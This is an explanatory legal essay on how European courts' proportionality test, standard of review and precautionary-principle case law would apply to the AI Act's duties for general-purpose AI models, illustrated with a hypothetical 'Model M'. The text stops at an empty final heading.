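# Applying the European proportionality test to general-purpose AI models

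## The proportionality test and why a model without a fixed use strains it

European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a public measure goes too far. They apply it to legislation, product bans, fines and orders to a single company. A court asks in turn whether the measure helps to achieve a legitimate aim and pursues it consistently (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well (necessity), and whether the burden is excessive relative to the benefit (balancing, also called proportionality in the strict sense). A measure that fails at any step is unlawful.

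Since August 2025, European Union law has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Those duties, and the decisions that enforce them, must pass the same proportionality test as a restriction on a toy or a pesticide. An authority can work out from a toy's known use who may get hurt, how badly and how often. It cannot work this out from a general-purpose model alone, because the model may end up in thousands of different products.

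### The three steps on an ordinary product

Small, powerful magnets are sold in sets as a desk toy. A child who swallows two of them can be seriously injured, because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the gut and damage the tissue caught between them. Suppose an authority bans every set whose magnets are both small enough to swallow and above a certain strength.

Protecting children from internal injury is clearly a legitimate aim, and the ban is suitable if it keeps the dangerous magnets out of homes. Consistency also matters, because the toy maker could fairly question whether child safety was really the aim if the authority left identical magnets on sale as costume jewellery.

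At the necessity step, the maker proposes alternatives to the ban, such as a warning label or a box that children cannot open. The court asks only whether each alternative would be as effective as the ban. A label does not protect a child who finds a loose magnet under the sofa, so it prevents fewer injuries and the ban survives the comparison. A ban on all small magnets, whatever their strength, would be harder to justify. If weak magnets cannot injure anyone in this way, a limit on strength protects children just as well and keeps weak magnets on the market.

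Balancing requires numbers, or at least orders of magnitude. If hospitals report two hundred operations a year (an invented figure), a court will readily accept the maker's lost sales. If they report one mild injury in a decade, the same ban would be hard to defend, even though it may still be suitable and the least restrictive way to prevent that injury.

### Legal bases and institutions

LexisNexis' *EU Law Proportionality* traces the Court of Justice's test to continental law. The main source is German law. In the late nineteenth century, Prussian administrative courts began to strike down police orders that went further than public safety required. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later extended this check to legislation, and the Court of Justice adopted the principle in European law from 1970.

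Two texts now set out the proportionality test. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the substance and legal form of a Union measure may go no further than is necessary for the Treaties' objectives. This binds the Union's institutions in everything they do, even when no one's rights are at stake. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012) applies when a measure limits a Charter right. For an AI company, the relevant rights are usually the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of expression and information.

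Article 52(1) of the Charter has more parts than the Treaty rule. Lenaerts (2012), in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*, sets out its conditions: the law must provide for the limitation, and the limitation must respect the essence of the right and pursue a legitimate objective proportionately. The essence of a right is not weighed against benefits, so a measure that destroys it fails however large its benefit. Neither the Treaty nor the Charter lists the three steps of the proportionality test. Both require necessity, and the Charter also requires that a limitation "genuinely meet" its objective, which is close to suitability. The courts derived the rest from the word "proportionality".

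The European Commission proposes Union legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) adopt it. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, acting through its AI Office, and every reference to the Office in the AI Act means the Commission. National authorities supervise most finished AI products, but the new Article 75, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves many products to the AI Office when the same company makes both the product and the model inside it. The Court of Justice of the European Union is responsible for review. A company challenging a Commission decision starts in that institution's lower court, the General Court, while national courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice itself.

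### How the AI Act fits duties to risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets obligations for AI systems according to the risks they pose and for general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A system is a product that a company builds around a model, which is the trained component. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into tiers of risk, and the Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

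The legal treatment of an AI system depends almost entirely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider's own brochure can therefore determine which rules apply. Software sold for filtering job applications is high-risk and carries heavy duties, while the same software sold for sorting recipes is not. A few purposes are banned, and others trigger only a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

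Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without reference to a purpose. The model must display "significant generality", be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be able to go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model.

A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The definition in Article 3(65) has several parts, and each of them matters in a dispute:

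- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that runs from the model's developer to the final user.

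High-impact capability is measured relative to competing models, and a model can qualify before anyone has found a harmful use for it. The Commission can establish it through technical evaluation or a designation decision, and the Act presumes it above a certain amount of training compute. Elsewhere the Act defines risk in the ordinary way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Article 3(2)). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this year's amendment did not change any of these definitions.

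### What model providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in their current form:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
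- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
- Publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and give information to downstream providers, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers based outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for open-source models.

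Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office;
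- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The Article 53 duties are mostly about paperwork, and their cost hardly depends on what people do with the model. The work required to assess and mitigate systemic risks can vary much more, because Article 55 does not specify how much assessment is enough or how far mitigation has to go. Article 56, which covers the codes of practice that providers may follow to demonstrate compliance, leaves this less open. It requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. It also acknowledges the "specific challenges" that arise from the ways in which risks may emerge along the value chain. The Treaty and the Charter already bind the Commission to proportionality, and Article 56 also writes it into the rules for the codes.

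A provider is presumed to comply with the law only if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a code does not create this presumption. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

### The law in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the first substantive amendment to the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late, and added two prohibitions. The duties of model providers kept their original dates, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses.

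| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, without fines |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending Regulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment and education |
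| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by a formal legal act. The legislature reasoned that the codes have "limited legal effect" anyway.

There is very little case law on any part of the Act. On 25 May 2026 Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two cases before the Court of Justice that invoked the Act's substantive provisions, C-806/24 and C-245/25, and knew of no earlier ones in any EU court. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. C-806/24 began with an unpaid telephone bill. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, and the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17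 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Smith thinks neither case can succeed on Article 86 yet. Neither concerns general-purpose models. As of late May 2026 there was no known ruling on the rules for those models, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them only ten weeks later. Predictions of how a court would treat these rules therefore have to be based on judgments about other subjects.

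### Model M

Model M is a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). That is enough training compute for the Act to presume high-impact capabilities, so its provider has duties under both Article 53 and Article 55. The provider sells access through an interface that lets customers send text to the model and get text back. Other companies have built Model M into a tutoring service for schoolchildren, a coding assistant and a tool that ranks job applicants.

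Those companies are downstream providers. Some of them may have fine-tuned Model M, or trained it a little further on their own data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model only in exceptional cases, so the model duties normally stay with the original provider.

The hiring tool is a high-risk system, and so is the tutor if it grades pupils or uses their results to decide what they learn next. Their uses and the people they could harm are known, but their high-risk duties start only in December 2027. The Commission can already enforce the duties on Model M, even though it is the only layer whose uses nobody can list.

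### Where the test runs short

The proportionality test needs an aim, a harm that the measure is meant to reduce, and some idea of how large that harm is. For the magnets, the yearly harm is roughly *n × p × s*: the number of sets in homes with children, the chance that a set injures a child in a given year, and the severity of the injury. Courts do not do this calculation, but they assume that somebody could, and sales figures and hospital records would supply much of the data.

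For Model M, the harm is the sum of *n × p × s* over every use, and the list of uses is open-ended. Its provider knows about the tutor, the coding assistant and the hiring tool, but not what customers will build later. Even for these three products, others hold much of the evidence. For example, the hiring company knows how many applicants the tool rejects, but Model M's provider probably does not.

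Suppose the AI Office wants Model M's provider to test, before each new version, whether the model ranks job applicants unfairly. That measure has a clear aim and a clear group of victims, because both come from the hiring tool. The obvious objection at the necessity step is that the hiring company could test its own product and would do it better. Now suppose the Office instead wants the provider to do more about systemic risk in general. The aim is then a list of public interests, from health to "society as a whole". To show suitability, the Office has to describe a route from the model to a harm and explain how the measure blocks it. A filter on code that could break into computer networks might block one such route, but it would also hinder customers who use the coding assistant to test their own defences.

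Necessity is even harder to assess, because two measures can be "equally effective" only if they reduce the same harm. A court cannot easily rank a filter against a stricter check on customers if the filter mainly stops amateurs and the check mainly stops organised criminals. At the balancing stage, the provider can put a price on engineers, delays and lost customers, but the Office may have only test results on what the model can do, which are weak evidence of how often anyone will use it that way.

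Ordinary products also have surprising uses. People commit crimes with kitchen knives, for example, and product law handles such cases partly through the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The AI Act applies this concept to AI systems too, but Article 3(13) defines the misuse as use outside the intended purpose. If a model has no intended purpose, this definition can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use. Model M can competently write both malicious code and a homework exercise, and the definition gives no basis for classifying only the first as misuse.

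The lack of a specified harm strains the proportionality test more than a model's generality does, and the prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 are good evidence of this. They can apply to a general-purpose image generator not designed for abuse if intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals, the introductory explanatory paragraphs of the European Union's amending Regulation, contain a short proportionality argument for the ban. They identify the people protected and the freedoms limited. They also note that the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts images made with consent, and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes.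 Another recital adds that providers remain free to develop the underlying technical capability.

That argument is thin on balancing. It contains no count of victims or estimate of cost, only the statement that the interferences are proportionate. A court would probably still accept it, because the harm is grave and specific and the safeguards are limited. Article 55 offers no comparable starting point. It requires Model M's provider to look for "possible systemic risks", and if the Commission thinks the provider has done too little, the Commission will have to identify the harm and estimate its size before a court can apply the test.

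## Identifying the measure under challenge and how strictly a court will review it

The standard of review is how closely a court checks the judgment of the authority that took the measure. It determines how much the Commission would have to prove about Model M's harms. European courts apply the same three-part test to a statute and to a customs ruling, but not equally strictly. Under lenient review, a measure passes the necessity step unless the authority was plainly wrong to reject a milder alternative, while under strict review the authority has to show that the alternative would not have worked. The strictness of review depends mainly on who took the measure and which right it affects.

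A challenger has to identify the measure first. If the Commission's AI Office orders Model M's provider to do more testing, the provider can challenge the order or Article 55, on which the order rests. The Commission issued the order, but the Parliament and the Council wrote the article, and courts usually give legislators more discretion than administrators.

### Legislation in complex fields

The classic example of lenient review is *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), known as Fedesa. In 1988 the Council banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. Companies that sold them argued that inspectors could not enforce the ban, because all meat contains natural hormones, and that the ban would create a dangerous black market. They also argued that information and advice would reassure consumers just as well, and that traders'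 losses were out of proportion to any benefit.

The Court of Justice stated the whole proportionality test and then loosened it. Because the Treaty gave the legislature political responsibility for farm policy, the Court would strike down a measure in that field only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The ban easily met this standard, because inspectors had other methods of control and the Council was entitled to think that labels would not remove the barriers to trade. The Court dealt with balancing in one sentence, holding that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses. It also declined to examine the companies' evidence that five of the hormones were safe, because it considered the disagreement among national authorities about the danger enough reason to leave the choice to the Council.

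In practice the Court is as lenient about necessity and balancing as it is about suitability, although "manifestly inappropriate" literally describes only a failure of suitability. A challenger who shows that a slightly milder law would have achieved the same aim will therefore normally lose.

Vodafone (C-58/08) extended this approach beyond farming. Four mobile operators challenged an EU regulation that capped both the retail prices customers paid for calls made and received abroad and the wholesale prices networks charged each other. The operators argued that the regulation had no valid legal basis and was in any case disproportionate, because a wholesale cap alone would have been less intrusive and competition would then have lowered retail prices. The Court held that the legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic or social choices that require complex assessments.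 A law based on such choices need not be the only or the best possible one, but it must rest on objective criteria.

The Court upheld the caps too, but this time it looked at the evidence. According to the Court's press release *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the average retail price was €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service, and the Commission had studied the alternatives at length before proposing the regulation. Few people choose an operator for its roaming prices, so operators had little reason to pass on a wholesale saving.

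The duty to have evidence can decide a case even under lenient review. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) on the Mobility Package, a set of rules for road haulage, repeats the lenient formula almost unchanged. It adds that the legislature must be able to set out "clearly and unequivocally" the basic facts behind its choice. Those facts can take any form, so the Parliament and the Council may rely on an impact assessment (the Commission's study of a proposal's likely effects), other studies or public information. They may also depart from the assessment's recommendations. The challenger still has to explain why the disadvantages outweigh the benefits.

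One rule in the package required hauliers to organise work so that drivers could return every three or four weeks to their home or to the company's base. Poland objected that this would cause 8.88 million return trips a year, but the Court upheld the rule because the impact assessment showed that most drivers already went home at least every four weeks. The Court annulled another rule, which required the vehicles themselves to return every eight weeks, because the Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to assess its proportionality (*The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package*, 2024). Lowet, commenting on the judgment, notes that pointing to data somewhere in an impact assessment was not enough when the assessment had not covered the obligation itself.

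### Technical decisions by EU bodies

An EU body that applies a law to one company has no political mandate to make broad choices, but it may have expertise that judges lack. The Court of Justice therefore leaves the technical judgment to the body but closely checks how the body reached it.

In the leading case, Technische Universität München had imported a Japanese electron microscope. Such instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. The Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent, so the university faced more than 31,000 German marks in duty. Earlier judgments would have let the Commission's decision stand unless it contained a manifest error (a mistake so clear that a court will correct it even where the authority has wide discretion) or a misuse of power.

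In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission needed discretion, but held that procedural guarantees are even more important when an institution has it. The Commission must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. It had done none of this properly. It had always followed a group of experts on such questions, yet nothing showed that the group's members knew the relevant sciences or had sought advice from people who did. The university had no chance to comment, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

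The Court declared the decision invalid without ruling on whether the Philips microscope was as good. A company that wins on this ground may therefore face the same decision again, with better reasons. The Court also explained that hearing the university mattered because the comparison had to follow the instrument's actual intended use, which the university, as importer, knew best. Model M's provider could not supply the equivalent information, because it knows its model's capabilities but only some of its uses.

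In Gauweiler (C-62/14), decided in 2015, the Court of Justice applied this approach to monetary policy. The European Central Bank (ECB) had announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of euro states in financial difficulty. The Court gave the ECB broad discretion because such a programme involves technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments, but repeated that it must examine the matter carefully and give reasons, as in the microscope case. The Court upheld the programme. It held that economists' disagreement about the programme did not prove a manifest error, and required only that the ECB use its expertise with care and accuracy.

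*Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) was about a far larger programme, which the ECB actually carried out. From 2015 the ECB bought government bonds to bring inflation back towards 2%. Purchases under this and two smaller programmes were to total €60 billion a month. In the preamble to its decision, the ECB said the programme was proportionate because interest rates were already at their lower limit and purchases of private assets had not achieved enough. The Court of Justice found no manifest error in how the ECB had defined its inflation aim and held the programme proportionate. It also took into account explanations that the ECB had published separately, for example in press releases.

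A court reviewing the AI Office's technical work would probably look to these cases and to Pfizer, the 2002 judgment on an antibiotic in animal feed, where the science itself was in dispute.

### Serious interference with fundamental rights

Digital Rights Ireland (C-293/12), decided in 2014, shows that a legislature can lose its wide discretion. A 2006 directive made telecom companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that the police could use them against serious crime. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A civil liberties group in Ireland and more than eleven thousand people in Austria challenged the directive in their national courts, which referred the cases to the Court of Justice.

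The Court held that the legislature's discretion depends on the field, the right at issue, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. Here the interference with private life was so extensive that review had to be strict. The directive passed the suitability step, because the records could help investigators, but failed the necessity step. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime. It also set no objective limit on the authorities' access and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first. The Court declared the whole directive invalid.

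The Court accepted a total ban in Fedesa because a partial one would be hard to police, whereas the main objection to the measure in Digital Rights Ireland was its breadth. EU legislators adopted both measures, but the right at stake was different.

Not every Charter right triggers strict review. The Court held in Sky Österreich (2013) that public authorities may limit the Charter freedom to conduct a business in many ways. A provider that relies on the Charter but complains only about cost and delay should therefore expect a court to review legislation leniently.

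### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's courts, applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the states that have signed it. It calls the discretion it leaves those states the margin of appreciation. In Handyside (1976), British authorities had seized a schoolbook with a chapter on sex. The court asked whether the seizure met a "pressing social need" and was proportionate. It found no violation, reasoning that national authorities were better placed to judge what their society's morals required.

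The margin tends to be wide for commercial advertising and for questions on which European countries disagree, and narrow for political speech and intimate information. In S. and Marper (2008), the judges unanimously found that the United Kingdom had exceeded its margin by keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. The Court of Justice later cited that judgment in Digital Rights Ireland.

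The European Union is not a party to the Convention, so Model M's provider could not bring a case against the AI Office in the European Court of Human Rights. It could bring one against a state whose national authority restricted the model, after exhausting its remedies in the national courts. The Strasbourg court's judgments also matter in the Court of Justice, because Article 52(3) of the Charter requires rights found in both texts to receive at least the protection the Convention gives them. The margin of appreciation is harder to apply there, because it rests partly on the idea that an international court should respect national differences, which is a weak reason for the Court of Justice to defer to the Union's own institutions.

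### Is lenient review still a test?

In its PSPP judgment of May 2020, named after the bond programme, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the review in *Weiss* too limited to count as a review. It held that both the ECB's decisions and the Court of Justice's judgment were *ultra vires*, or outside the powers that the Treaties confer.

When the Court of Justice reviewed the ECB's bond-buying programme, it asked only whether the ECB had made a manifest error, gone manifestly too far or caused manifestly disproportionate disadvantages. It left the programme's economic effects out of the balance. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected to both, as summarised in its *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). By November 2019 the central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of bonds under the programme. The purchases made government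 borrowing cheaper, cost savers money and kept unviable companies alive. The German judges argued that if nobody has to weigh such effects, an institution with limited powers can gradually extend those powers. They barred Germany's central bank from taking part after three months unless the ECB showed, with comprehensible reasons, that it had weighed these effects.

The Federal Constitutional Court found that it could not tell whether the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, because the ECB had documented no balancing. According to the full judgment (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020), the ECB also chose not to take part in the oral hearing.

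The Court of Justice replied to the German judgment within days that it alone can declare an act of an EU institution invalid, since otherwise the same act could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. Marzal (2020), in *Is the BVerfG PSPP decision "simply not comprehensible"?*, applies the German judges' harshest phrase to their own decision and thinks they chose it to humiliate. *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a critique by a German public lawyer, objects that the judges never discussed whether EU law requires an institution to include its whole balancing exercise in its published reasons.

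Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2021) read the German judgment more sympathetically. They agree that the Court of Justice is deferential towards EU institutions, and they understand the judgment as a demand that the Court review the ECB's motives. On this view, the proportionality test can "smoke out" an institution that uses a power for a purpose it does not admit. A court that looked only for manifest errors might miss such a purpose if, for example, the Office presented an AI measure as protection against systemic risk but designed it to favour European providers.

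The dispute ended after the ECB supplied documents and the German parliament declared itself satisfied. The Commission opened and then closed proceedings against Germany in 2021, and the Court of Justice still follows Weiss. The German judges' objection still has force where a court accepts an institution's bare statement that its measure is proportionate. But four years after the German judgment, the Court of Justice annulled the vehicle-return rule for much the same reason those judges had given, a lack of evidence that anyone had assessed the burden. That ruling makes it hard to call lenient review empty.

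### Four challenges over Model M

Suppose first that Model M's provider attacks Article 55 itself. The two-month period for a direct action ran out in 2024, so the provider would have to challenge the article while contesting a Commission decision, or persuade a national court to refer the question. The Court of Justice would almost certainly apply the "manifestly inappropriate" standard, because regulating AI involves political choices and complex forecasts and the provider's main complaint would be cost. The provider's best argument would be that the legislature had too little evidence. The Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission's proposal and impact assessment, much as with the vehicle-return rule. But they could still rely on any other information they had at the time, including public research on what such models can do. Article 55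 would probably survive, since it also leaves providers considerable freedom in how to comply, which makes its burden easier to defend.

A classification decision is closer to the microscope case. Suppose the provider argues that Model M poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission rejects the argument. The General Court can fully check whether the model crossed the compute threshold, because that is arithmetic. Deciding whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models takes technical judgment, which the court would correct only for manifest error. The provider's chances are better if the Commission ignored the provider's test results, relied on experts in the wrong field or reused the reasons it gave another company. The nearest precedents are the General Court's 2025 judgments on Zalando and Amazon, which the Commission had designated as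 very large online platforms.

A court would probably review some parts of an access order more strictly than others. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, but only to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Whether one of these conditions holds is partly a legal question, and judges do not defer to the Commission on legal questions. Whether the evaluators need the source code, or could learn enough by sending the model text through its ordinary interface, is a more technical question. On that question, the court would check that the Commission had examined the matter carefully and given specific reasons, and it might review this more closely than usual because the code is a trade secret. If the order also covered users' stored conversations, that part would need a much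 stronger justification.

The fourth challenge would meet the strictest review. Suppose the Office requires the provider to keep every conversation with Model M for a year and scan it for signs of a planned cyberattack. This resembles the scheme in Digital Rights Ireland but is in one respect more intrusive, because it captures what people write. In that 2014 case, the Court found the essence of the right to private life intact partly because the companies did not keep the content of communications. The Office would need clear limits on whose conversations the provider keeps, for how long and who may read them. A duty to review only accounts that had already triggered a specific warning would have a much better chance of being upheld.

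The Office might try to avoid strict review by requiring only "effective mitigation" and leaving the provider to choose scanning itself. This probably would not work if scanning were the only realistic way to comply. In Poland v Parliament and Council (C-401/19, 2022), the Court of Justice considered a copyright rule that never mentioned automatic filters but in practice forced large platforms to use them. The Court attributed the resulting limit on users' speech to the legislature. It upheld the rule because it had safeguards for lawful uploads, including a bar on measures that block them and a way for users to complain.

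## Showing that a risk is more than hypothetical

However strictly a court reviews a measure, it needs to know what danger the measure addresses. For several of the harms attributed to AI models, nobody can yet prove that the danger is real. The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act against a risk before science has established its existence or extent. They still need evidence, and the courts have worked out how much mainly in disputes about food and farming.

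### The ban on British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle, and scientists suspected that it came from contaminated feed. An interim order of the European Court of Justice records that the United Kingdom had restricted feed since 1988 and later banned the sale of the cattle parts most likely to carry the infection, including the head and spinal cord.

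In March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers announced a possible link between BSE and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. Within days the Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and beef products to any country. Britain had been exporting beef worth more than £520 million a year, according to The Independent. The Commission admitted in its decision that it could not take "a definitive stance" on whether people could catch BSE.

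In *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), the National Farmers' Union argued that the existing controls were enough and that some of the banned products, such as semen, gelatine and young calves, carried no risk. The Commission replied that, since the announcement, BSE had to be regarded as a hazard to people and not just a cattle disease, and that British controls had gaps. More than 11,000 BSE cases had never been traced to their herd of origin.

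The Court of Justice upheld the ban and, on the same day, rejected a parallel challenge by the British government (C-180/96). It held that, given the great uncertainty about the risk, the Commission could act without waiting until the reality and seriousness of that risk became fully apparent. Courts have repeated that rule since, including in judgments on pesticides and on the fuel additive in Afton.

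The Commission had a fairly easy case because independent scientists had pointed to the link, the feared harm was death, and the ban was temporary and subject to review. A ban is harder to justify when the authority's own scientists think the evidence is too weak.

### Pfizer and the scientists who disagreed

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to a class called streptogramins, which doctors in some countries used against human infections. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related medicines would then stop working.

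Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. Its veterinary laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The Commission then consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, its independent expert body on feed.

The committee was not persuaded, and the resulting judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), quotes its objections at length. The Danish laboratory had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and from patients. The committee pointed out that the gene was present in only a minority of the animal strains but in a much larger share of the resistant human samples, and suggested several explanations other than transfer. The laboratory had also shown resistance passing between bacteria in a dish, but it had used a single strain chosen because it exchanged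 genes easily, so the result showed at best the highest possible rate. Danish hospitals were also managing resistance well. Fewer than 1% of their samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections, were resistant to the antibiotic methicillin, compared with 30% in France.

The committee concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general concern about resistance genes in livestock, but thought the risk could not be fully assessed until someone had measured how much resistance passed to people. Days later Denmark submitted a study on live rats as further evidence of transfer. The committee replied in one sentence that the study added nothing new. In December the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway, and required the Commission to re-examine the ban within two years.

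Pfizer argued that the Council was demanding "zero risk", a standard no product can meet because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless now and always will be. Pfizer thought the institutions had to show that the harm was probable, even if it had not yet happened.

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, agreed with Pfizer that zero risk is not a permissible standard, but upheld the ban. It distinguished a hazard, meaning any product or process capable of harming health, from a risk, which also depends on how probable the harm is. An authority does not need conclusive evidence of a risk, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the finding of a risk. The authority may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (English wording of the judgment as quoted in Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*).

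The court then held that the political institutions decide what level of risk society should not have to accept, while independent experts assess how large the risk is. In setting that level, the institutions may take into account how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. In court, they have to show that the experts' assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed and gave them an objective scientific basis for finding a risk. They don't have to prove that the harm will occur.

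### Why the Council could depart from its committee

In Pfizer, the General Court held that an expert committee only advises, because its members have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. Yet the Council could not ignore the committee's opinion, although its lawyers had said at the hearing that nothing in it could affect the Council's position. An authority must check whether the opinion is complete, consistent and relevant. If it rejects the conclusions, it must give reasons at a scientific level at least equal to the committee's. It can base those reasons on a second opinion, other evidence of similar weight, or the parts of the committee's reasoning it accepts.

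The Council had mostly taken the last course. The committee had doubted that resistance passed from animals to people in normal conditions but had not ruled it out, and the Council drew a more cautious conclusion from the same data. The rat study was harder to rely on, because the committee had never properly assessed it. The court refused to treat the committee's one-sentence reply as a scientific opinion, because the reply gave no reasons and did not follow the committee's own procedure. Only exceptional circumstances could excuse the lack of a proper assessment. Segnana recounts that the court found such circumstances because the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had left the institutions well enough informed to judge the study.

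The severity of the harm also helped the Council's case. Resistance is virtually irreversible, so the medicines could have failed before better data arrived. Danish doctors hardly used streptogramins, but this made little difference because the institutions were entitled to keep as many antibiotics as possible in reserve.

The court noted several times that the committee had "not excluded" transfer. That is a weak basis for the judgment, because on its own it would let an authority ban anything that scientists cannot rule out, which amounts to the zero-risk standard. The judgment is easier to defend on the evidence the Council had. Danish scientists had found the gene in animals and in patients, and had evidence, from the laboratory and from live rats, that it could transfer. Resistant infections were already a serious problem in hospitals abroad. Nobody knew how often resistance moved from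 farms to people, but there was some evidence for every step. If the Danish authorities had argued only that bacteria sometimes exchange genes, their case would have been close to conjecture.

### Alpharma and evidence from similar products

The institutions had no committee opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The feed committee had declined to examine it because it thought another committee should, and that committee's report was not due until 1999. The manufacturer, Alpharma, argued that the Council had to wait.

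In Alpharma (T-70/99), the General Court criticised the Council and held that the institutions may act without their scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of objectivity. Confusion between committees did not excuse them. They also could not rely on the discussion of the science in the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, where national officials sit. That committee was a political body, however well qualified its members, and its published minutes contained no structured scientific analysis.

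The ban survived because the institutions also had the feed committee's opinions on three related antibiotics and reports by the World Health Organization and several national bodies. The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), describes this as a "horizontal approach", in which scientific knowledge about a class of antibiotics justified a rule for every antibiotic in it that doctors also used.

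The Alpharma judgment also shows how to set out a risk that depends on several events. The parties agreed that bacitracin zinc endangered health only if three things were true: its use in feed made bacteria in animals resistant, that resistance could pass to people, and the drug then became less effective against dangerous infections. Alpharma disputed the third, arguing that doctors barely used the drug, which can poison the kidneys. The court replied that member states had authorised about a hundred human medicines containing it. The Council had suggested that the drug might help against certain resistant gut bacteria, but Alpharma was right that studies published before the ban had found it almost useless for that purpose.

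The court also judged the ban using only the information that the institutions had, or should have had, when they adopted it.

### Cases where the evidence fell short

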